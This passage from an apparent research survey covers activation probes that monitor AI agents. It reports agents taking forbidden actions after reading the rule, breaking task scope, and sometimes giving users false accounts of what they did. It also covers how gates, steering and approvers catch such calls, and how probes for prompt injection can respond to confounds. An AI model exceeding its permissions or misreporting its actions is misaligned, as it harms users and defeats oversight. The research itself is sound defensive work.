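For Claude Opus 4.8, m is 9.4%, q is 22.7%, and f, estimated from the audit, is 9.5%. The corrected rate is 22.6%, compared with 30.0% if every verdict is treated as right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its scope far more often, in an estimated 62% of runs after the correction, although it was somewhat less capable when the tasks had no scope. Both rates would probably be lower in everyday work, where an agent usually has a permitted way to finish its task.

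Training a probe on such runs requires labels for individual calls. If runs were labeled by their deliverables alone, hundreds with forbidden calls would count as clean examples. Even careful labels are somewhat uncertain. When five people marked the calls in another 100 runs, they agreed unanimously on whether a run contained a violation in only 68. A probe's output could therefore differ from a label because the boundary between allowed and forbidden calls is unclear.

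### Matched authorised and unauthorised worlds

Fayyazi and colleagues avoid much of this doubt by writing the permission into each task as a single fact. Their benchmark, CAPE-Bench, has 24 task templates on matters such as access rights, backups, spending and data sharing. Each task has two versions, or worlds, that differ only in that fact. In one task, an agent has to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month, and stopping one group of servers would be enough. The agent is allowed to stop them in the authorised world, but in the unauthorised world it reads that another team has reserved the servers and that nobody may stop them. The tools are simulated and don't enforce the rule, so the forbidden command works if the agent tries it.

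After reading that the action was forbidden, Qwen3.8 27B took it anyway in 2% of runs, Muse Glimmer 30B in 3%, gpt-oss-20b in 5% and Gemma 4 26B in 13%. Some agents then gave the user a false account of what they had done.

To forecast a violation, Fayyazi and colleagues fitted linear readouts to the residual stream at five depths and averaged their scores. The readouts used the covariance-corrected difference of means, with a stabilised covariance estimate. They compared the averaged score with two monitors that read text. One is a word-count classifier trained on the same labels. The other is Qwen3.8, which reads the history and the agent's reasoning without task-specific training. All the test runs used new scenarios.

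Some templates produce many more violations than others, so a readout could score well by recognising the template. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each model and template and take a weighted average:

AUROC = Σ (n_k / N) × AUROC_k

Here n_k is the number of cases in group k, and N is the total. The table pools the four agents. The language model scored only part of the data, so small gaps between its column and the others mean little.

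| Moment and comparison | Activations | Word-count classifier | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 | not reported |
| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 | not reported |
| Just before the call, against other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
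| Just before the call, against the same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Just before the call, against both | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

The early forecast is barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.58. It beats both text monitors on the same cases by a statistically significant margin, but it is far too weak to use as an alarm. The forecast becomes strong only when the agent has finished its reasoning and is about to write the call, and by then the text monitors do about as well. Before the decisive fact appears, the two worlds are identical, so no monitor could tell them apart, and the scores were between 0.48 and 0.51.

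The rows of the table also measure different things. In the first row, every agent has read that the action is forbidden, and the label records whether it will act anyway, so the task is to predict behaviour. The fifth row comes closest to testing a judgement of authorisation, because every agent is about to take the same action and only the permission differs. Both text monitors did better than the activations on this row, but they had an advantage because the text they read states whether the action is allowed.

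### Effects on violations and permitted work

Fayyazi and colleagues then used the readout as a gate. They set its threshold to flag 10% of authorised actions in the development data. On new data it flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of authorised actions. When the gate flags a call, the system discards the agent's turn and has the agent write it again under steering. To find the steering direction, they had the agent continue several times from the same point. They averaged the activations of the continuations that kept to the rules and subtracted the average for those that did not. The continuations share the same context, so differences in topic largely cancel out.

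Steering every turn, whether or not the gate flagged it, also reduced the share of authorised turns in which the agent made progress, from 89% to 59% for Gemma and from 84% to 35% for Qwen. When only flagged turns were steered, the share was 82% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen. An agent that does nothing commits no violations, so this damage would not have been visible without the authorised world.

Correcting a single turn often only postponed the violation. With Gemma, gating one turn reduced violations in that turn from 41% to 5.5%, but most of the prevented violations happened within the next six turns. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore applied the gate to every call. In another version, the system steers the agent at the first flag and sends later flags to an approver, who can allow or block the call. The table shows each result without and with the gate.

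| Model | Violations, gate on every call | Authorised work completed, gate on every call | Violations, gate with approver | Authorised work completed, gate with approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68% → 15% | 100% → 94% | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% → 63% | 94% → 92.5% | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 38% → 17% | 100% → 100% | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% |
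| Qwen3.8 27B | 41% → 5% | 96.5% → 91.5% | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% |

The violation rates are much higher than the 2% to 13% above because these runs restart just before a point where the agent had broken a rule. The gate also reduced false reports, mostly because there were fewer violations to misreport.

With gpt-oss, violations remained common even though the readout flagged most of them, probably because steering worked poorly on this model. In a separate test of single turns, 51% still contained a violation after gating. The system runs the steered turn without asking the approver, so sending the first flag to the approver as well might help, though it would cause more interruptions.

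The approver in this experiment is a simulation that applies the task's own rule, so it always has access to the correct permission. In Gemma's unauthorised runs it received 51 requests, blocked 29 and approved 22, which were allowed actions that the readout had flagged by mistake. A language model used as the approver agreed with the simulation on only 61% of requests and denied many that were permitted. The results held when the model could pass unclear cases to a person, which it did with a quarter of them. However, Fayyazi and colleagues tested this version on recorded requests, not in live runs.

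A gate that used the language model to read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations as the activation readout did. The readout's advantage at this point is speed, since it takes less than a tenth of a second per call and the language model takes about 33 seconds.

### Whether the readout detects a belief

Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the readout detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. One reason is that it partly transfers to types of rule left out of fitting. It distinguished unauthorised actions from the same actions when authorised with an average AUROC of 0.81 on left-out types, compared with 0.90 when it was fitted on every type. The AUROC was only 0.64 when the left-out type was rules about costs and service levels, which set budgets and limits instead of granting permissions.

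In prompt-injection tests on AgentDojo, the readout flagged only 7% of gpt-oss's injected calls and 9% of Gemma's. The agents' reasoning shows that they took the injected text for the user's own request, which may explain the low rates. A readout of an agent's belief should not flag an action the agent believes is authorised. After Fayyazi and colleagues refitted the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the gate cut the rate of successful attacks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, with almost no effect on ordinary tasks.

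Both findings also have a simpler explanation. In CAPE-Bench, the unauthorised world contains a sentence such as "stop allowed: no". A trace of such sentences in the activations could raise the score even if the agent infers nothing from them. An injected instruction contains no such sentence, so the score would stay low.

One result fits poorly with the belief account. Fayyazi and colleagues fitted a second probe to recover the decisive fact from activations at the moment of the violation. It recovered the fact in 94% of Muse's violations but only 3% of gpt-oss's, although the gate flagged at least 84% of gpt-oss's violations. If the gate detects a belief that depends on this fact, the second probe should recover the fact more often. That probe may work poorly on gpt-oss, but the two readouts can't both be reliable measures of what the model has registered.

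The gate also has no effect when the agent breaks a rule without having read it. On an airline customer-service benchmark, gpt-oss often cancelled bookings that it had never looked up. It violated the rules in about 15% of runs with or without the gate. To catch these violations, an operator needs a monitor that itself looks up the rule.

### Forecasting a file overwrite

A narrower experiment from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, shows how well activations can forecast an action when the label doesn't depend on permission. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, Sarfati gave a coding agent real bug reports under two kinds of instruction. One asked it to fix the bug. The other asked only for a diagnosis in a new file and forbade any change to existing files.

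The software labels calls without a judge. It computes a hash of every file before each run and again after every call. A hash is a short code that changes if the file's content changes. A call counts as an overwrite if a file that existed at the start of the run has changed or disappeared.

Sarfati's first probe had an AUROC of 0.981, but this was largely an artefact of the agent's tools. The agent had a separate editing tool and used it for 561 of 579 overwrites, so a score based only on which tool came next had an AUROC of 0.959. Sarfati then removed the editing tool, which left the agent with bash, a program that runs typed commands. In 300 new runs, the agent made 7,914 calls, of which 546 were overwrites.

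About nine in ten of these overwrites used a short Python script, but so did thousands of harmless calls. Sarfati paired nearly every overwrite with a harmless command that worked the same way, from a similar stage of a different run. The probe therefore had to distinguish a Python script that changes a file from one that doesn't. The probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activation at the token that opens a tool call, before the agent has written any of the command.

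On 350 calls from four software projects that the probe had not seen, the AUROC was 0.986. Several checks make a shortcut less likely:

- A probe trained to distinguish Python from other commands scored 0.655 on the same calls.
- A score based on the stage of the run, the length of the prompt and whether the agent had written any reasoning reached 0.576.
- Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.494.

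The agent's reasoning block was empty in half of all turns with a tool call, even though the agent ran at the highest effort setting. A monitor that depends on the reasoning has nothing new to read in these turns, but the probe still scored 0.978 on test calls with no reasoning. On calls with reasoning, the probe scored 0.994, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.893 from the reasoning alone. The agent tended to write about what the code should do and rarely mentioned that it was about to change an existing file.

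The forecast doesn't reach far ahead. A similar probe, fitted to the token just before the tool call, scored 0.962 when applied one token earlier and 0.771 when applied 16 tokens earlier. This agrees with Fayyazi and colleagues' finding that the signal is strong only once the agent is about to act.

Most of the probe's errors concern the difference between trying to change a file and succeeding. Its five false alarms on the matched calls were mostly failed edits, such as those whose search pattern matched nothing. The hash label marks these as harmless, but Caldwell and colleagues would count a forbidden attempt as a violation. The changes the probe missed were mostly indirect, such as those made by a program that rewrites files as a side effect.

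In 4,974 calls across both sets of runs, the agent never changed an existing file when its instructions forbade it, so every overwrite in the experiment was permitted. The probe predicts whether a file will change, but nothing in its training would teach it to distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones. Nobody has tested it on forbidden changes, where the activations might look different.

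### Combining a forecast with a record of permissions

A monitor can still use such a probe if it gets the permission from somewhere else. Suppose that the developer with the slow page asks for a diagnosis, and that the service keeps a record, A, of the types of action that the developer has authorised. At first, A contains reading files and creating a report. Before each call, the monitor computes the probe's score, g(h), and raises an alarm if

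g(h) > τ and "change an existing file" ∉ A

Here τ is the threshold. If the agent is about to rewrite the code, the score is high, and the monitor holds the call because the record doesn't allow changes. The developer then reads the diagnosis and writes, "Go ahead and fix it." The service adds changes to the actions allowed in A. The next edit may get the same score, but it no longer raises an alarm, and the probe doesn't have to be retrained.

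In Sarfati's results, the probe caught 93.8% of overwrites in the test projects at the chosen threshold. It also flagged 10 of 600 calls from runs that allowed only a diagnosis. Those runs averaged 21 calls, so there would be roughly one false alarm every three runs. Interrupting the developer each time would be annoying. The monitor could instead wait for the command, run it on a copy of the files, and compare hashes before running it on the originals. Sarfati likewise recommends pairing the probe with an exact check, which would also catch the indirect changes that the probe misses.

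If the agent is not allowed to change any existing file, the service can write-protect those files, and the forecast adds only an early warning. The forecast seems more useful for actions that are hard to block or undo, such as sending a message, though each type of action would need its own probe and test.

The record also can't be more specific than the forecast. If the developer allows changes to the page's layout but not to its payment code, a forecast that some file will change isn't enough to tell whether the call is in scope, so the monitor has to wait until the command names the file. Even a simple record needs clear definitions. The probe flagged 60% of the agent's edits to files the agent had created during the run, and the developer may not mind those edits.

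Someone also has to keep the record correct, because the developer states their wishes in ordinary language and software that turns them into entries can misread them. Fayyazi and colleagues' approver shows why this step matters, since authorised work suffered when a language model had to decide whether a request was permitted.

### Evidence that a model represents permission

A probe that made the record unnecessary would have to recover the permission itself, whatever the agent was about to do. There are four cases to distinguish:

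| | The agent is about to take the action | The agent is about to do something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Authorised work | An unused permission |
| **Forbidden** | A violation | Restraint |

A readout of permission should have one value across the top row and the other across the bottom row. Fayyazi and colleagues trained their gate to give high scores only to violations. An agent that reads the rule and first asks the owner of the servers counts as a negative example, just like authorised work. A high score therefore means that an action is both forbidden and about to happen, which is the right signal for a gate but doesn't isolate permission. Fayyazi and colleagues also cite negative results in which probes detected an agent's situation and not its next action, so a new probe should have to give the correct result across both rows.

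The wording of the rule should not reveal the answer either. Instead of "stop allowed: no", a task could state that approval for the shutdown ends at 14:00 and that it is now 15:00. In the authorised world the two times would be swapped, so both worlds would contain the same words and a word-count classifier should score 0.5. A probe that still distinguished the worlds would have to use the result of comparing the two times, which is much closer to a judgement than a trace of a single sentence is.

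Permission should also change during a run. If the owner approves the shutdown and later withdraws the approval, a readout of permission should change twice while the proposed action stays the same. Finally, an agent could receive false information about what it may do. A readout of the agent's own judgement should then follow the false information, even though the environment's label stays the same. The AgentDojo result suggests this, but the injected calls there differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides the agent's view of who authorised them. A cleaner test would keep the action fixed and vary only whether the agent sees a forged approval.

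## Control experiments on what a probe has learned

Testing on held-out data can show that a probe has memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a confound, because the confound is usually just as common in the held-out data. The confound may be the topic or length of an answer, the pair of instructions in conflict, or the template of a task. It may also be the number of steps an agent has taken so far, which predicts failure if failing runs last longer than successful ones. A probe for prompt injection may respond to any unusual passage in the input, regardless of its content.

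### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for scope on a coding agent's calls, and every out-of-scope call in the training data edits a file while every in-scope call reads one. Each activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the call is out of scope and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 if the call edits a file and 0 if it reads one. The difference of means is (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (1, 3). The midpoint, (0.5, 1.5), has a score of 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5, which is its dot product with that difference.

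In the test data, the developer has asked for a fix, so edits are in scope. The agent also opens a password file without authorisation.

| Data | Call | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Out-of-scope edit | (1, 3) | 10 | Out of scope |
| Training | In-scope read | (0, 0) | 0 | In scope |
| Test | In-scope edit | (0, 3) | 9 | Out of scope (wrong) |
| Test | Out-of-scope read | (1, 0) | 1 | In scope (wrong) |

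The AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0, even though the first entry records the scope of all four calls and a probe that used only this entry would get them all right. The training data gave the researcher no reason to prefer that probe. So a probe that succeeds in training may not be using the judgement, and its failure on new data doesn't show that the activations lack it.

### Shuffled labels and random directions

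The easiest control is to shuffle the training labels and fit the probe again. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this, balanced accuracy fell from 0.97 to just under 0.50. A much higher figure would have suggested a fault in the procedure, since shuffled labels leave no real relationship to learn. But shuffling also breaks the link between the label and any confound, so the probe in the worked example would pass this control.

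Yen (2026) found in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* that a probe applied to a new kind of data needs a stricter comparison. Yen altered a year in each of several biographies, then told Qwen2.5 7B to split them into separate claims and correct any errors. Some claims restored the true year and others copied the altered one. Yen then applied a probe to these claims without refitting it. The probe had been fitted on question-answering data, where passages either agreed or conflicted with the known answer. At the last layer, it distinguished restored years from copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

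This evidence that both kinds of conflict share a signal is weaker than it looks, because random directions in the same layer had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same claims, even after Yen set aside the most extreme 5%. There were only 170 claims, and they probably differed in a few simple ways that many directions can pick up. After correction for the 21 layers tested, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer. That result disappeared when the random directions varied in the same way as the claims' activations. A transferred probe should therefore be compared with the whole spread of random directions' scores, not just their average of about 0.5.

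### Baselines that don't use activations

A metadata baseline is a classifier that uses only simple facts about each example, such as its length or template. In the worked example, a rule that checks whether the call edits a file has a training AUROC of 1.0, which reveals the problem without any new data. For instruction conflicts, a metadata baseline accounted for much of the probes' accuracy. A bag-of-words baseline uses only word counts, so it tests how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels.

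If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the probe reads anything beyond the cues the baseline could use, although it might. If the probe scores higher, the researcher has ruled out only those cues as the full explanation for its score.

A more demanding control uses examples whose wording suggests the wrong label. Choo and colleagues include such requests for each of their three questions. On the 73 requests with misleading wording about whether anything in the world would change, Llama 3.1 8B's probe was right 97.3% of the time and the word-count classifier 79.5%. The figures were 72.7% and 61.0% for whether a request needs outside information, and 67.1% and 44.3% for whether it needs further processing. The probe was most accurate on the first question, which is the closest to scope, but so was the word-count classifier, so the wording may have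 been less misleading there.

### Matched pairs

Researchers can remove a cue by building pairs that differ only in the intended judgement. If the worked example had paired each out-of-scope edit with the same edit in scope, the difference of means would have been (1, 0), and the probe's output would not have depended on whether the call was an edit. Fayyazi and colleagues used this design when they compared unauthorised actions with the same actions when authorised. Choo and colleagues used it to control for topic in half of their training requests, which came from scenarios that each contain one request of every class. Within these scenarios, topic could not indicate the class.

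Both examples in a pair have to be in the same set, either training or test. Yen first divided the question-answering examples at random, which often put one example of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, because the training example most similar to a test example had the opposite label. With the pairs kept together, accuracy was 0.56. If near-copies had the same label, as reworded questions do, separating them would raise accuracy instead.

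Matching removes only the differences the researcher thought of. For instance, the sentence that grants or refuses permission still differs between Fayyazi and colleagues' two worlds.

### Held-out families

Leaving a whole dataset, task type or kind of error out of training tests whether a probe relies on cues that researchers haven't identified. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests linear probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets. AUROC was 8.4 percentage points higher when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples than when they came from a dataset left out of training.

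*Goal-Drift Probes* combines this control with one for position in the episode. An agent based on Qwen2.5 7B worked through multi-step tasks in a simulated household, and probes predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The failure probe probably hadn't just learned which tasks are hard, because it also worked on types of task left out of its training. This was a possibility because other probes could identify the type of task with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. The researchers then removed from the activations everything that varied linearly with the step number. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so a score that rises steadily through the episode can't explain the result. The removal leaves nonlinear relationships in place, so a probe could still respond to the middle of an episode, for example.

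### An untrained model

The last control is to fit the same kind of probe to a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses this control for Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes can recover the board position from the trained model's activations but not from an untrained network's, so the information comes from what the model learned rather than from the architecture alone.

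The activations of a network with random weights still contain some information about the words in its input, so a probe on them can often detect a keyword. If that probe does as well as the one on the trained model, the label was probably easy to recover from the wording. A clear advantage for the trained model is harder to interpret, because training also improves a model's representation of topic, style and programming language. It would also improve the representation of "this call edits a file", so the probe in the worked example could pass this control even if it only detects file edits.

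### Forecasts that describe the situation

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tests whether three methods can forecast harmful text or tool calls before a model generates them. It finds that each method's readout mostly reflected something other than the coming action.

The first method used the direction that separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from the original model. It distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 1.000. But the score never crossed its alarm threshold at 143 points just before the model's turn, or in 342 examples where the model continued with an unsafe response. Fine-tuning can change activations in many ways unrelated to the next action. These counts concern only one threshold, so the score may still have ranked some unsafe cases above safe ones.

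Fomin and colleagues wrote unsafe openings to responses by Llama 3.1 8B and used the activation at the last token to predict the model's behaviour. Probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above that of always predicting the more common outcome. Fitting probes on one subject area and testing them on another brought no gain in five of the six combinations.

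Subject area alone could produce figures like these. Suppose the model continues the unsafe response 95%, 80% and 40% of the time in three equally large areas. A score that only identified the area would have an AUROC of 0.80 and beat the constant prediction by 6.7 points, even though it could not distinguish between cases within an area.

The third method used directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a scenario where an agent can commit blackmail through a tool call. The emotion scores described the scene meaningfully. Fomin and colleagues then compared two versions of the scenario with the same opening. The activations were indistinguishable until the inputs first differed, as they must be while the text is the same. Steering with the emotion directions was also weak evidence that emotion plays a special role, because comparisons with unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather,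 made the effect look less specific.

Fomin and colleagues' results count against taking a direction that describes a model, a subject or a mood and using it as an alarm for actions. They don't contradict the strong forecasts of unauthorised calls and file overwrites, which came from probes that learned from the actions themselves and worked only when the agent was about to write the call.

### A near-perfect score for a banner

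Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (AUC is another name for AUROC), examined a probe for prompt injection in a web-browsing agent. The agent's model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reads both text and screenshots. The researchers replayed 80 recorded browsing tasks and inserted a malicious instruction at one step of each, as a banner on the screenshot, as hidden text in the page's structure, or in the output of a tool.

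The linear probe distinguished steps with a malicious banner from clean steps at an AUROC of 0.998. It passed the usual checks for memorisation. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492 on the real test labels, and changing the penalty on large weights made little difference to the result.

Li and colleagues then drew other banners in the same position and colour on the same screenshots, and scored them with the same probe. The last column shows how well the probe ranks the malicious banner above each alternative, with 95% intervals.

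| Banner | Against clean steps (AUROC) | Malicious banner against this one (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327–0.647) |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585–0.867) |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970–1.000) |

A banner of scrambled text set off the probe as reliably as an attack did, so the figure of 0.998 is not evidence that the probe recognises malicious instructions. The probe mostly responds to text on a banner. It may also respond somewhat to meaning, because the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless one in 18 of 20 pairs, but 20 test tasks and five harmless texts are too few to establish this. The scrambled banner also kept the attack's punctuation and capitals. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, which appears to describe the same experiment, also concludes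 that the controls don't prove that the probe ignores content.

On attacks in text, the probe scored 0.705 for hidden page text and 0.771 for tool output, while a classifier using just four numbers scored 1.000 on both. One of these numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean step and positive for every attack. A monitor in use wouldn't have the clean version, but the baseline still shows that comparing attacks with clean steps can't establish that a probe responds to the meaning of the text. When Li and colleagues replaced the malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe usually gave the harmless version the higher score.

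They propose a protocol for future studies of this kind:

1. Fit a metadata baseline on the same training and test data as the probe, separately for each place where an attack can appear.
2. For visible attacks, add matched harmless versions, and report how well the probe distinguishes the attack from each of them as well as from clean steps.
3. Calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because steps within a task resemble one another.

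A study may then claim that its probe distinguishes clean steps from this attack on these data. However, it cannot claim that the probe detects malicious content if the metadata baseline does as well as the probe, or if the interval for the scrambled version includes 0.5. Li and colleagues devised these controls after seeing the 0.998 result and tried them on one model, so they present the protocol as a candidate.

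The second step would be valuable for other injection probes, such as Dong and colleagues', which may respond to any directive in a tool output. Testing that probe on harmless directives of the same length, in the same tool outputs, would show whether it responds to anything beyond the presence of a directive.

### Separating a judgement from its expression

Jang and colleagues reverse the usual matched design by keeping the judged material the same and changing only how the model must answer. For example, a model judges the same answer to a question twice, once with "Yes" meaning correct and once with "A" meaning correct. Any difference between the two activations comes from the instruction:

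d = h(Yes/No) − h(A/B)

They collected such differences for many inputs and five forms of response, and added pairs of ordinary and negated questions from other tasks. Most of the consistent variation lay in a few directions, typically eight. If the columns of a matrix E contain these directions, the corrected probe is

w′ = w − EEᵀw

Moving an activation any distance along these directions does not change the corrected probe's score. In the worked example, if E contained only the second entry, w = (1, 3) would become w′ = (1, 0). Finding E requires no labels for the judgements, although fitting w does.

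The table shows the AUROC on instructions that Jang and colleagues left out when estimating E. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe fitted directly on the instruction being tested, which is roughly an upper bound.

| Task and instruction | Model's stated answer | Original probe | Corrected probe | Probe fitted on this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
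| Correctness, "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The signal for the judgement therefore remained under all of these instructions, even where the model's answers became unreliable. Entailment (whether one statement follows from another) is the task closest to groundedness. However, E included negated questions from other tasks, so negation wasn't entirely new to the method. Without those questions, the corrected probe reached only 0.733 on the negated correctness question.

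Removing random directions did not help, and neither did removing the directions that best identify which instruction the model received. The relevant directions seem to concern what an answer means, and they matter mainly in the later layers. Halfway through the model, the original probe scored 0.783 on the negated correctness question without correction, so moving the probe there would solve most of the problem.

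A signal that survives a change of instruction could still be a property of the input. A question that looks difficult looks equally difficult under every instruction, and models get difficult questions wrong more often. The probe already reached 0.741 before the model had been asked to judge anything, compared with 0.812 just after the question. To partly address this, Jang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, each with its correct option and one wrong option, so that difficulty couldn't reveal the label. Probes fitted on these scored between 0.85 and 0.89.

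### Results that survive the controls

The best reply to the sceptics comes from experiments that use matched examples and also test the probe on new kinds of case. Sarfati's overwrite probe still worked when harmless commands closely resembled the overwrites, and Yeats and colleagues' probes partly transferred to tool-call errors absent from their training data. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* does both. The researchers fitted a linear probe on pairs of Python functions, one with a security flaw and the other with that flaw repaired, so that each pair shared a purpose and most of its wording. They then tested the probe, without refitting it, on publicly disclosed flaws of types absent from the training data. They report a signal that is missing from the same model's answers when it is asked directly.

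A probe that had learned only the topic of the code would fail such a test, and one that had learned the signs of a single type of flaw would do poorly on other types. A probe could still pass both controls by using length, because repairs often add a check and the safer version may therefore tend to be longer whatever the flaw. A baseline that used only length would show how much this matters.

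## Intervention experiments on whether the model uses the signal

A probe can pass every control and still detect something that does not influence the model's behaviour. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a true-or-false bit from activations without error, yet small pushes along the fitted direction had no effect on the model's answers in two arms of the experiment. Later layers use only some of the information in the residual stream. Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

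### Adding and removing a direction

Steering, as in the experiments on conflicting instructions, adds a direction v to the activation at a strength α, so that h′ = h + αv. Removal, also called ablation, subtracts the activation's projection, which is the part of h that lies along the direction. If v̂ is the same direction scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

For example, if v̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then h·v̂ is 3, and removing the component along v̂ leaves (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). A probe with weights v̂ scores 0 on this result, and on any other activation treated the same way.

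Behaviour changes only if later layers respond to what was added or removed. Suppose, for simplicity, that they respond only to the dot product u·h. Steering changes it by α(u·v), and removal changes it by −(h·v̂)(u·v̂). If u is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v̂, both changes are zero, however accurate the probe is.

Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to change the behaviour, and removal tests whether the direction is necessary for it. Suppose a probe finds a direction for "forbidden" in a coding agent that leaves files alone when the developer asks only for a diagnosis. If the direction is sufficient for restraint, adding it should stop the agent from making edits that the developer has allowed. If it is necessary, removing it should lead the agent to edit files when asked only for a diagnosis. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, if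 two signals can each hold the agent back, each is sufficient, but the agent will still leave the files alone when only one is removed.

The steering experiments on operator-user conflicts and unauthorised calls tested sufficiency, meaning whether changing the signal is enough to change the model's behaviour. Adding almost any large vector to the activations can disrupt a model, so these experiments need a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

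### Switching an agent's choice of tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether a direction is enough to change which tool a model calls. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the prompt's last token over two or three example requests. To switch a call from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two averages once, usually with α = 0.7, and let the model write the rest of the call normally.

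An earlier abstract of the same study reports that steering switched the tool in 77% to 100% of cases across 12 models trained to follow instructions, using single-turn prompts that gave only the tools' names. The revised paper counts a switch only if the model writes the target tool's full name. On this stricter measure, the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters switched in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs from 15 tools. Without steering, they named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs in the models tested with them.

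Many of the failures occur because steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the tool's name, and four of the 15 names begin with "get". Steering from `get_weather` towards `get_news` produces "get", and the model then writes `get_weather` anyway. This limits the possible switches to 165 of the 210, and the three best models achieved 161 to 163.

Steering might also make one word more likely without changing the choice of tool. To test this, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names. At the last layer, steering then switched at most two pairs. In the middle layers of three models, it still made 92% to 100% of its original switches, so part of the choice exists before the model selects a word. The earlier abstract attributed nearly all of the effect to the removed part, but the revised experiments support this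 only for the last layer.

In another test, they took two requests that call for different tools and copied the difference between the requests' activations from one run to the other. Where this had an appreciable effect, copying only the part along the steering direction produced 30% to 84% of that effect. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than steering alone provides, because the change is no larger than the natural difference between two requests.

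After a switch, the arguments often adapted to the new tool. When Gemma 3 4B switched from the weather tool to search, it changed the argument from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". But the arguments adapted about as well when Wu and colleagues wrote the new tool's name into the prompt, so the name alone could account for this. Other arguments fitted the tool's format but not the request. When steered from the alarm tool to directions, the same model turned "Set alarm for 7am" into a request for a route to the nearest hospital, which could still pass a check of the call's format.

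The tool averages can also warn of a wrong choice. If t₁ and t₂ are the two averages closest to the current activation, the warning depends on the gap

gap = cos(h, t₁) − cos(h, t₂)

A small gap means two tools are nearly tied for the request. The earlier abstract reports that two Gemma models made 14 to 21 times as many wrong calls on requests with the smallest gaps as on those with the largest. In the revised paper, the gap predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models, but each model made only 13 to 61 errors. On three of the four, the gap was a better predictor than the model's confidence in the first token. Comparing the probabilities of the full tool names worked about as well as the gap but took much more computing time.

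All these results concern which tool the model selects, not whether it is allowed to use that tool. The difference between the averages for `create_note` and `send_email` would be the same whether the user had permitted or forbidden emails. A near-tie doesn't indicate a violation either, because an agent can choose a forbidden tool when no other tool is a close second. Wu and colleagues say that independent permission checks remain relevant.

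### Repairing a forgotten assignment

A model can also fail to use information that a probe can recover. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studies this with lists that pair eight nouns with eight action words, a much simplified version of the rules an operator might put in a prompt. Each prompt contains one list and 64 random tokens as a distraction, and asks for the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are drawn afresh for every prompt, so the model cannot know the answer from training.

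For each model, they fitted probes on 200 prompts, used another 200 to choose the best layer, and tested on a final 200 so that the choice of layer would not inflate the result. Fourteen of the 16 models made enough errors to analyse. On the prompts these models got wrong, the probe identified the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice from the list.

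A probe might do this by picking the most recent task, or one that stands out for some other reason. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe whose output didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight. The probes' average accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than that, so they detected a signal that depended on which noun the question named.

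The repair uses disagreement between the probe and the model. If the model's answer is e and the probe's is c, the intervention adds

α‖h‖ × (μ_c − μ_e) / ‖μ_c − μ_e‖

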